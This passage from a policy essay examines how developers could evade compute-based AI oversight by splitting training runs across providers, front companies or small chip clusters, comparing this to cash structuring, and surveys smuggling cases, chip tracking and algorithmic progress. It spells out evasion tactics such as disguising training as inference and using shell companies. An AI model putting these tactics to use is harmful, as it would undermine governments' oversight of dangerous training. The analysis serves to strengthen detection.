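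Splitting a training run to stay hidden wastes compute, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Even imperfect detection can therefore make splitting inefficient.

### Telling training from other work

Seferis and Fist argue that developers can't evade the sorting by disguising a job, because they can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that training needs. This argument is persuasive for total FLOP and speed, but weaker for the bandwidth between machines, which low-communication methods reduce. A high measurement on any one of the three is enough to flag a job, though, so a developer would have to lower all of them.

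Such a cautious rule would produce false alarms. A company that serves a popular chatbot may run many thousands of chips at once without training anything, and it would exceed the speed limit every day. Training and inference do look different in normal use, and Heim and Egan's December 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, lists the signs. Inference sends a steady stream of small messages to many addresses and often slows down at night, while training keeps large numbers of chips in constant contact with one another and sends little outside. But a developer could hide training by imitating some of the signs of inference, and Seferis and Fist themselves mention fake internet traffic as one disguise.

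Ansari reports that software trained on records from an MIT computing cluster automatically identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who were trying to fool it, and its accuracy falls when training is spread across providers.

Ansari also describes a RAND analysis in which splitting looks easier to hide. RAND calculated that the developers of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, could in theory have disguised the training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. RAND would rather rely on measurements that reveal a customer's identity and intent than on a compute threshold.

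The BLOOM example is consistent with Seferis and Fist, who aim to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because all of BLOOM falls below their first flag. But it raises the question of how small a job providers would have to notice if developers became good at splitting training into many small pieces. The table gives three possible levels. The prices assume that 10^26 FLOP cost $155 million in 2024. The last column is an upper bound, which assumes that all the AI chips Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 ran for a year at 40% of peak speed and that customers divided the computation into jobs of exactly that size.

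| Jobs flagged from | Price in 2024 | Most jobs possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $155 million | 2,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.55 million | 200,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | $15,500 | 20 million |

The true numbers would be much lower, because the largest companies use most of their chips themselves and run them on far bigger jobs. Even the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP is only about a hundredth of the 20.8 million currency reports that US institutions filed in fiscal year 2023. At 10^22 FLOP, the ceiling is about equal to the number of reports, and those running the jobs would include university labs and serious hobbyists.

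### Which providers, and whose names

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run. They say the exact number doesn't matter, but the assumption makes sharing information look easy. According to Tan, the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider. A B200 is roughly twice as fast as an H100, so those chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a hundred days. Smaller providers matter even more when a developer splits a run, because a company too small to host the whole run might easily host a tenth of it. The reporting system would have to include every provider able to host a piece.

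They also assume that providers will report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer numbers instead of names to protect privacy. They acknowledge that such reporting exists only in part today, and that the main obstacle is getting the United States, the European Union and China to cooperate. Heim and Egan add a domestic problem, since competitors that exchange customer information may break antitrust law. They suggest that providers report only to the government, or use a cryptographic technique that tells a provider only whether a customer close to the threshold is also using a lot of compute elsewhere.

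Detection then depends on knowing who the customer is. Providers collect names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, which Seferis and Fist consider enough to link each job to a customer. Banks collect at least as much and still struggle with customers who act as fronts. Tan mentions anonymous shell companies, which hide who owns the customer, and virtual private networks, which hide where the customer connects from. Identifying customers by number protects their privacy, but two shell companies with the same hidden owner would have different numbers.

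Heim and Egan proposed requiring providers to ask for a customer's key staff and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company). They expected this to be cheap because a US registry of company owners was due to start in January 2024. The Treasury has since cut that registry back severely, so a provider would have to rely largely on what the customer says. The new BIS rule has the same problem, because a provider must know where a customer's ultimate parent is to tell whether the rule applies.

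Governments could avoid some of this by restricting all foreign customers instead of only suspect ones. Tan notes that this would cost providers a lot of revenue and anger allied governments. Hardware controls alone already stretch BIS, so providers would do most of the checking under either approach.

A smurf who deposits $9,000 needs only a bank account, whereas each of the hundred shell companies in the earlier example would spend about $1.5 million. Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that renting more than 512 AI chips at once usually required negotiation with the provider. A new company with no products or staff would invite questions if it placed an order that size. This protection weakens as the training run is split into smaller pieces.

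### Watching below the threshold

Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Egan recommended in their comment to the Commerce Department that it monitor use below the 10^26 threshold, partly because developers might split their training runs. They supported the threshold itself because it would spare almost everyone. Banks in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, and Heim and Egan argued that rules for compute would affect far fewer customers.

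Under their mild version, providers would tell the department every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. A jump in small rentals from China, for example, might indicate split training runs, or Chinese companies moving minor work abroad to free their own chips for training. Because the department would see totals without names, it could detect a change but not identify who was responsible.

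They also wanted providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold, and suggested internal warnings at 50% and 80% of it. This catches a developer who uses most of the allowance at one provider and the rest at another, but a developer who divided the run equally among three would never pass 34% at any of them. Seferis and Fist's flags start at 1%, which would pick up that developer but also many more customers. To catch runs split into more pieces, providers have to start flagging customers at a lower level.

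More than two decades passed between the introduction of the currency report and that of the current suspicious activity report in banking. For compute, the proposal to look below the threshold came before any duty on cloud providers took effect. Its advocates could draw on the example of banking, which Heim and Egan cite when they discuss evasion.

A flag at 1% of the threshold would also cover far fewer customers in compute than in banking. For cash, it would apply to deposits of $100, and so to nearly everyone with a bank account. For compute, it would apply to customers who spend at least about $1.5 million, or perhaps $310,000 by 2029. A small actor with a few million dollars would be in the provider's records, but it would owe no reports, and the provider would not contact it unless its jobs seemed to be part of a larger training run.

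The consequences of a flag matter more to such customers. A cloud provider facing repeated inspections over a customer who spends $300,000 might close the account, as many banks do after two suspicious activity reports. Nobody has tried this for compute, so any estimate of how often providers would close accounts is a guess.

### What the US Constitution allows

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements that banks keep records and report large cash transactions. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that customers have no protected expectation of privacy in records such as cheques and deposit slips, because they have given that information to the bank. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

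Cloud billing records fit the third-party doctrine fairly well. A customer who rents 290 chips for a hundred days necessarily shares that information with the provider, which needs it to send a bill. Lu accepts that the doctrine may limit privacy protection for such usage data, and that governments can probably require providers to report objective measures like processing power or training time.

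Lu argues that encrypted content is different because customers who take steps to keep the provider out haven't shared it with anyone. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data, and Amazon and Microsoft let them keep the only keys. All three also sell confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware meant to keep out even the cloud company. Lu thinks forcing a provider to hand over content protected in these ways may be an unconstitutional search. A provider that searches customers' data only because the government requires it may count as an agent of the government. Lu adds that making companies write tools to break their own encryption would probably be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

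Most of the data Seferis and Fist need (chip types, hours, bandwidth and traffic volume) is on the permitted side of this line. Inspecting flagged jobs is harder. Usage data may show that a job could be training, but finding out what the model is, or whether a hundred jobs are training the same one, may require looking at the content. Future chips might be able to prove what they were running without revealing the customer's data, but Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building this into AI hardware would take two to four years. Until then, an inspector may have to ask the customer.

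The 2024 proposal would have required providers to report not only usage data but also training runs for models with capabilities that could help with cyberattacks. It did not explain how providers should judge this. Lu thinks such subjective reports raise First Amendment concerns that routine figures do not. If so, the suspicious activity report, which depends on a bank's judgment, would be harder to copy than the currency report, which depends on a dollar amount.

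The courts might also object to a very low threshold. In *Shultz*, Justice Powell joined the majority but warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine to a week of a phone's location records and held that police generally need a warrant for them. A record that a company rented 290 chips reveals little about anyone's private life, but reports on everyone who spends $15,000 on computing would come closer to the cases that worried the justices.

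Foreign customers have much less protection, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not cover foreigners outside the United States. Tan points out that US intelligence agencies can already use surveillance law to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, which is one argument for letting Chinese companies keep renting from them. The 2024 proposal dealt only with foreign customers, but a system to enforce a threshold like California's would also have to cover American developers, who could challenge it in court.

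## Whether chips can be tracked when sold in small lots

A developer that owns its chips can split a training run without any cloud provider seeing the work. To find such a run, a government has to know where the chips went. No government has tracked chips for this purpose, but the United States has tried to keep advanced chips out of China, and the smuggling that followed is the closest thing to smurfing yet observed in compute.

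### Smuggling through front companies

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants. In a Tampa case, the listed buyer was Janford Realtor, a real-estate company that prosecutors say never completed a property deal. In Houston, prosecutors allege that a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods as SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist. In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Exports to those countries needed no license at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States.

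*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same route in four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. A front company placed the order, the documents listed a recipient that never received the goods, and a Southeast Asian middleman sent them on to China. The US suppliers sold the chips legally, and the diversion happened further down the supply chain.

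A fifth case, against people linked to the US server maker Super Micro Computer, is larger than those four combined. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, reports that prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over servers worth at least $2.5 billion. One of them, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

According to EconoTimes, the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. At eight chips each, which is usual for AI servers, they would have held nearly 17,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China and that the inspectors saw nonworking dummies. A recording from the eve of a Commerce Department inspection that December captured a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun allegedly answered questions while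 posing as a law firm's assistant. He pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026.

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China this way. The five US cases involve about $3.5 billion of hardware. At roughly $31,000 for an H100 in 2025, that money would buy about 110,000 chips, but the cases probably involved fewer because a server's price covers more than its chips. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate of 140,000 is nearly five times the 29,000 H100s that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in a hundred days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believes smuggling is happening (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

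The buyers behind these purchases seem to have been large. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announces charges against Greg Lui, who owned a technology company near Los Angeles, involving more than $300 million worth of servers. The FBI alleges that he sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. None of the five cases appears to involve a small actor buying a few chips for itself. But prosecutors prefer big cases, so a trickle of small purchases could have gone unnoticed.

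The smugglers in these cases used fronts, as in smurfing, but did not split their purchases into small lots. Small deposits help a launderer because the reporting rule doesn't cover them. The controls on China apply whether a smuggler buys one server or a thousand, so splitting an order gains the smuggler little and adds freight and broker fees. It made more sense to lie about the destination, though an exemption for small quantities would have given smugglers a reason to split orders as well.

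### An exemption for small orders

The Biden administration wrote a rule like that in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, would have controlled chip exports worldwide. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, describes its three tiers of countries. The first kept nearly free access to chips, and the second faced a national cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

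The AI Diffusion Framework exempted small orders to second-tier countries. According to *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), a notice to exporters, each end user could receive up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 15,840, so each end user could receive about 1,700 H100s a year, worth roughly $53 million. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that these orders did not count toward the national cap.

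The exemption made structuring attractive. Seventeen companies buying up to the limit could have gathered about 29,000 H100s in a year. Thirty could have imported more than the country's entire cap without any of their chips counting against it, and each would have looked like a modest customer. Egan and Heim warned of this danger in 2023.

The exemption had some safeguards. Distributors could not use it, the limit applied to each end user's total for the year, and a buyer that reached the limit had to notify BIS. Banks use a similar safeguard when they add up one customer's deposits. But thirty shell companies with one hidden owner would still have had thirty separate allowances.

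Nobody found out how well the limits worked, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left a bigger gap than the exemption. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* quotes former State Department official Chris McGuire as saying that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could now buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a license. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* reports a claim that they had acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. If so, they had little need for front companies or small orders. The Commerce Department issued guidance at the end of May 2026 that such sales required a license.

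The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) formally rescinded the diffusion rule, including its small-order exemption. It instead requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely places for diversion, so splitting an order no longer helps a buyer there. But companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, and Janford Realtor was a Tampa company. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

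The new rule sets a threshold of 12 million units of computing power, or about 760 H100s, for data centers that rent capacity to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up "linked data centers," meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a unified whole. So an operator can't escape the threshold by spreading 2,000 chips over four linked buildings.

### How many chips are hard to find

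Barnett writes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI computing power, which makes most of it easy to track. Those data centers must still number at least in the dozens, since Epoch AI found that the largest held less than 2% of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Barnett gives no figure for chips outside the large data centers, but he points out that their number matters more than their share. If only 1% of chips were untracked, that would be 157,000 H100-equivalents, enough for five 10^26 FLOP runs at once if someone could bring them together. Banking authorities, by contrast, can miss a lot of cash without any single launderer becoming much more dangerous.

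New chips are easier to track than chips already sold, because a few factories make nearly all new chips. Smuggled chips leave no reliable sales records, and some governments keep chips at military sites that they would not want rivals to inspect. Barnett adds that a state might stockpile chips before a ban it expects.

### Tracking chips after the sale

A license lets officials check a buyer once, before delivery. Ansari observes that export controls depend on somebody being able to verify who uses the chips afterwards and notice if they move to a third country, but provide no means of doing either. A registry that recorded each chip's owner and site from the factory onwards would help with verifying who uses the chips. But it would depend on owners reporting every resale, and a smuggler would report that the chips had not moved.

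Location verification would test such reports. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key held in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply that takes ten milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 1,000 kilometers. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server over fiber in less than 26 milliseconds. If a chip stops replying, somebody has to find out whether it has broken, gone offline or moved.

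The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location pings as the options. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips.

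The bill had not become law by December 4, 2026, but its chances looked good. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported a move in July to add it and two other chip measures to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and that the text could appear within days.

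How much the Act achieves will depend on which option the Commerce Department picks, since any one of them would be enough to meet the requirement. The blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The Super Micro allegations support this objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare dummies and swap stickers. An attestation is weaker still because it is only the buyer's word.

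Pings are harder to fake, but they reveal only where a chip is. A chip in Malaysia would pass every test even if a hidden principal controlled it through a shell company. The House text also covers only chips exported or transferred abroad, not chips sold within the United States. A developer in Texas could buy 30 lots of 100 chips through 30 companies, and neither the Act nor the export rules would reveal it.

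### Informants and inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check one another's compliance with AI rules. Besides monitoring known data centers, states would have to make sure that nobody had hidden "large, decentralized collections of AI chips." Officials can't attach monitoring devices to chips they haven't found, so they would have to rely on informants, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but uncertain in effect, because their success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

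Splitting a cluster into more sites makes each site harder to see but brings more people into the secret. Suppose each person involved has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, perhaps for a reward. With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. With 1,000 people, it is over 99%. The real odds would be lower where a government screened its technicians and threatened their families, and people's decisions would not be independent of one another. Still, involving more people raises the evader's risk of betrayal, just as it does for a launderer who uses more smurfs.

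Smaller sites give inspectors less evidence. Ansari notes that electricity use can reveal large clusters and that infrared cameras can detect the heat of undeclared data centers. Nobody has published how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw about 20 kilowatts, a load that a small factory could hide. That is 480 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with roughly 3,600 a day for training BLOOM.

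### Registering clusters of more than 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the treaty on which Barnett's regime is based. The treaty aims to postpone AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

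To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power use, inspections and intelligence. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a single one poses little threat to the upper limit. But it would pass the lower limit, 10^22 FLOP, in 18 days, so that limit would rely mostly on people obeying it.

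The draft treaty also defined a cluster as chips that were at the same location, were in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or had been networked by their owner to work together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 gigabits because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. They wanted to ensure that ordinary people would never break the rule by accident. At the time, developers considered ordinary internet connections far too slow for training large models.

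Low-communication training undermined that assumption. Google's four-region run, for example, used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The draft's third test already prohibited secret distributed training, but the draft gave inspectors little chance of finding it. An evader could collect thousands of chips in groups of 16 or fewer, which were exempt from registration. If inspectors found one group, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

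In April 2026 MIRI's researchers added a second limit, which requires a cluster to be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed is below the original limit. Memory matters because each site in low-communication training usually holds a full copy of the model. Nvidia's older A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but has less than a third of its speed by the treaty's measure. Under the old definition, an evader could have put 50 A100s, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory, at one unregistered site, while the memory limit allows only 16.

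It also limits the size of the model. Training software stores several numbers for each parameter. If these take about ten bytes, 1,280 gigabytes would hold a model of perhaps 130 billion parameters. To train a larger one, an evader would have to split the model itself among sites, which would have to exchange results at every step, as the machines in Pluralis's experiment did.

MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. A state that considered the model vital might accept the higher cost, so the number of sites is probably the greater deterrent, since someone would have to rent, power and repair each one.

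This resembles what happened with cash. A rule exempted small amounts, people saw that a large operation could avoid it by splitting into small amounts, and the rule was extended to cover them. The memory limit would also burden some honest owners. A university lab with 32 A100s, which together are only about as fast as ten H100s, would now have to register, although that is still far more equipment than a household would buy.

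Congress had to make structuring a crime in 1986, whereas the treaty's draft already banned the equivalent conduct. MIRI's researchers changed the draft only to make violations easier to find, so the memory limit is closer to the Treasury's power to lower the reporting threshold in chosen areas. They also acted before any state had adopted the treaty, so they could tighten it without burdening anyone. Congress and the Treasury were reacting to depositors who had already found a gap in the reporting rules.

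Under the treaty, governments could count the chips, an advantage that bank regulators lack. MIRI expects the coalition to find a very large percentage of them when the agreement begins, leaving little for an evader to hide. But MIRI also estimates that a secret frontier run would take tens of thousands of sites, and ten thousand sites with 16 H100s each would hold only 160,000 chips. That is about 1% of the stock at the end of 2025, and close to CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled into China in a single year. The chips would cost about $5 billion. By Epoch AI's rough rule that a run across 10,000 sites needs about six times as much compute, they could match an ordinary 10^26 FLOP run in under four months. To rule that out by itself, the first count would have to find more than 99% of all chips.

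## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, so a developer who is willing to wait may be able to train the whole model below a threshold, without a front company or a false shipping label. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that spreading a run over 64 sites multiplies its compute by 2.25. One of the slower estimates of progress in training methods implies that waiting a year cuts the required compute by two-thirds. A launderer with $1 million in cash gains no comparable advantage by waiting.

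### Cheaper chips and better methods

A given capability gets cheaper to train each year because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and algorithmic progress reduces the arithmetic needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year and algorithms by about 3, which together would make a given capability about four times cheaper each year. The hardware figure is close to the factor of 1.4 a year implied by the earlier price projection for a 10^26 FLOP run.

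In 2022, for example, researchers found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), this alone cut the compute needed for a given quality of prediction by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. Developers can use a better method in their next training run, without waiting for a new chip to be designed and manufactured.

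Cheaper chips and better methods affect a FLOP threshold differently. Cheaper chips let more people afford the operations needed for a given capability without changing how many are needed, while better methods reduce that number.

The boundary between the two is blurry. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, points out that engineers work hard just to keep ever-faster chips busy. If a company uses the same share of its chips' peak speed this year as last year, this work adds nothing to its measured algorithmic progress, even though the share would have fallen without the work.

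### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations measured how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles. Researchers had already found that the prediction error L falls in a regular way as a model grows:

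L = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The study added time to this equation by counting each parameter and each word of text for more in later years. A 2022 model then behaves like a larger 2012 model trained on more text. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the gains in N and D multiply.

The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3.

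The study covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and prompting methods, which have since become a large source of improvement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical prediction error after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. A measure based on pretraining alone would show almost no progress across the three models.

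Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later measured capability more broadly in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is specific to the test, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. This lets them compare models that were never scored on the same test. GPT-4, released in March 2023, gets a capability of 1.60, while GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model released in 2024, gets 1.66. By this measure, algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

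The method reduces all of a model's abilities to one number, which predicts some test results poorly. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. A developer who wants a single skill may therefore need much less compute than estimates based on that number.

The sixfold figure may also be too low. Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company used. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If recent models took less compute than researchers assumed, better methods must account for more of the improvement.

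Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by as much as 60 times a year. The highest estimate comes from a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty that Barnett builds on. It measures how quickly later developers match a capability that someone has already demonstrated. Their task is easier than the first developer's because they know the goal is reachable and can often learn from a stronger model's outputs. This estimate fits a small actor's situation better than the other two do. But small models tuned to do well on known tests can look more capable than they are, so 60 is probably best treated as an upper bound.

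Any of these rates could change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, used data OpenAI had published on 13 of its models. The models' prediction error on a fixed set of text fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten times and adds that measures of overall capability have not sped up to match. The text came from OpenAI's own code, so some of the improvement could come from more code in the training data. Larger training runs could also explain some of it. The data give more reason to doubt that the threefold or sixfold rate will last than to adopt a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that algorithmic progress comes mostly from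 ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may take over relatively early.

### When sixteen chips are enough

The draft treaty would let anyone keep at most 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Running at 30% of peak speed, these chips perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, it needs about 660 times what these chips can do in a year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the gap closes in log(660)/log(r) years, which is 5.9 years if r is 3, 3.6 years if r is 6 and 1.6 years if r is 60.

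The table applies the same calculation to other limits, showing how many years pass before a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today fits under each one.

| Limit | FLOP | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| What $3 million bought in 2024 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| First flag in Seferis and Fist's plan, and the treaty's cap | 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
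| Sixteen H100s for a year | 1.5 × 10^23 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Level below which the treaty requires no approval | 10^22 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

A developer would not need to split a run of 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A run that size suits a model of roughly 35 billion parameters, which fits easily in the memory of sixteen H100s. The chips would sit in two ordinary servers, so training would not need to send data over the internet. A cloud provider renting them out would see a modest customer paying its own bill.

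These figures cover only the time until the run becomes small enough to start, and the run itself then takes a year. They count only the final run's compute, although developers usually use compute on experiments and failed attempts as well. They also assume that the small actor has good training data and knows the latest methods, which the leading companies often keep secret. If those companies keep their best methods secret for two years, the small actor reaches the capability two years later.

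The biggest doubt is whether improvements made on huge training runs work equally well on tiny ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little at small scale, or even hurt, and become useful only as runs grow. In an example with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text uses only part of the model, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Davidson thinks this hardly distorts progress as AI companies probably measure it, because they likely compare their methods every few months, when the scale has changed little. A small actor uses hundreds of times less compute than those companies use to test their ideas, so it could miss much more of the gain. If half of each year's sixfold gain, measured on a log scale,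 appeared only in large runs, the small actor's efficiency would grow about 2.4 times a year, and sixteen chips would be enough after about seven years instead of 3.6.

Other assumptions make the wait look too long. The calculation holds the chips fixed, but an actor who spends the same money on newer chips gets a further 1.3 times as much compute each year, which shortens the wait from 5.9 years to 4.8, or from 3.6 to 3.2. That gain doesn't apply to the treaty's limit, which is measured in H100-equivalents. The calculation also ignores released models, and an actor who starts from one can skip most of the training.

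Barnett's limiting case is a single consumer graphics card. A good one runs at about a tenth of an H100's speed, so a year of its time would be enough after about ten years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, six and a half years if it falls sixfold, and three years if it falls sixtyfold. Such cards have little memory, so many capable models would probably remain out of reach for longer.

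Cutting the treaty's exemption from sixteen chips to eight would delay small actors by eight months if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, by under five months if it fell sixfold, and by two months if it fell sixtyfold. Each further halving would add the same short delay and bring many more owners under monitoring. Barnett writes that governments would probably need to limit research as well if they wanted to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

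Algorithmic progress also weakens Seferis and Fist's assumption that a forced delay of three years is effectively safe. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a task that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 5 × 10^23 in three years, half their lowest flagging threshold. A developer who waited could then run it as a single job that the provider would never count toward any total. The delay would still be useful if defenders took advantage of it.

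### Why the largest developers get there first

As training becomes more efficient, more actors can reach a given level of performance, which Pilz, Heim and Brown call the access effect, and each actor can get a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. If training becomes six times as efficient, a company with 10^27 FLOP can train a model that would previously have taken 6 × 10^27, and a group with 2 × 10^24 can train one that would have taken 1.2 × 10^25. The company still has 500 times as much compute as the group, which is why Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter new dangers first.

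They conclude that it is especially important for large developers to test their models for new risks and share what they learn. With that warning, governments could also slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities. This is the strongest reason to concentrate oversight on a few large developers, even if small ones eventually catch up.

The length of the warning depends on how fast the compute needed falls. If a company needs 10^27 FLOP to reach a new capability, a group with 2 × 10^24 FLOP can follow after 5.7 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, 3.5 years if it falls sixfold and 1.5 years if it falls sixtyfold. A company that uses ten times as much compute extends its lead over the group by about two years at the slowest rate, but by only seven months at the fastest. The performance effect therefore always favors large developers, but it can leave everyone else little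 time to prepare.

If a given level of AI capability can help someone build a biological weapon, a small group that reaches it is dangerous however far ahead the best models are. Better models reduce that danger only if defenders use them, for example to find and fix weaknesses before the group reaches that level.

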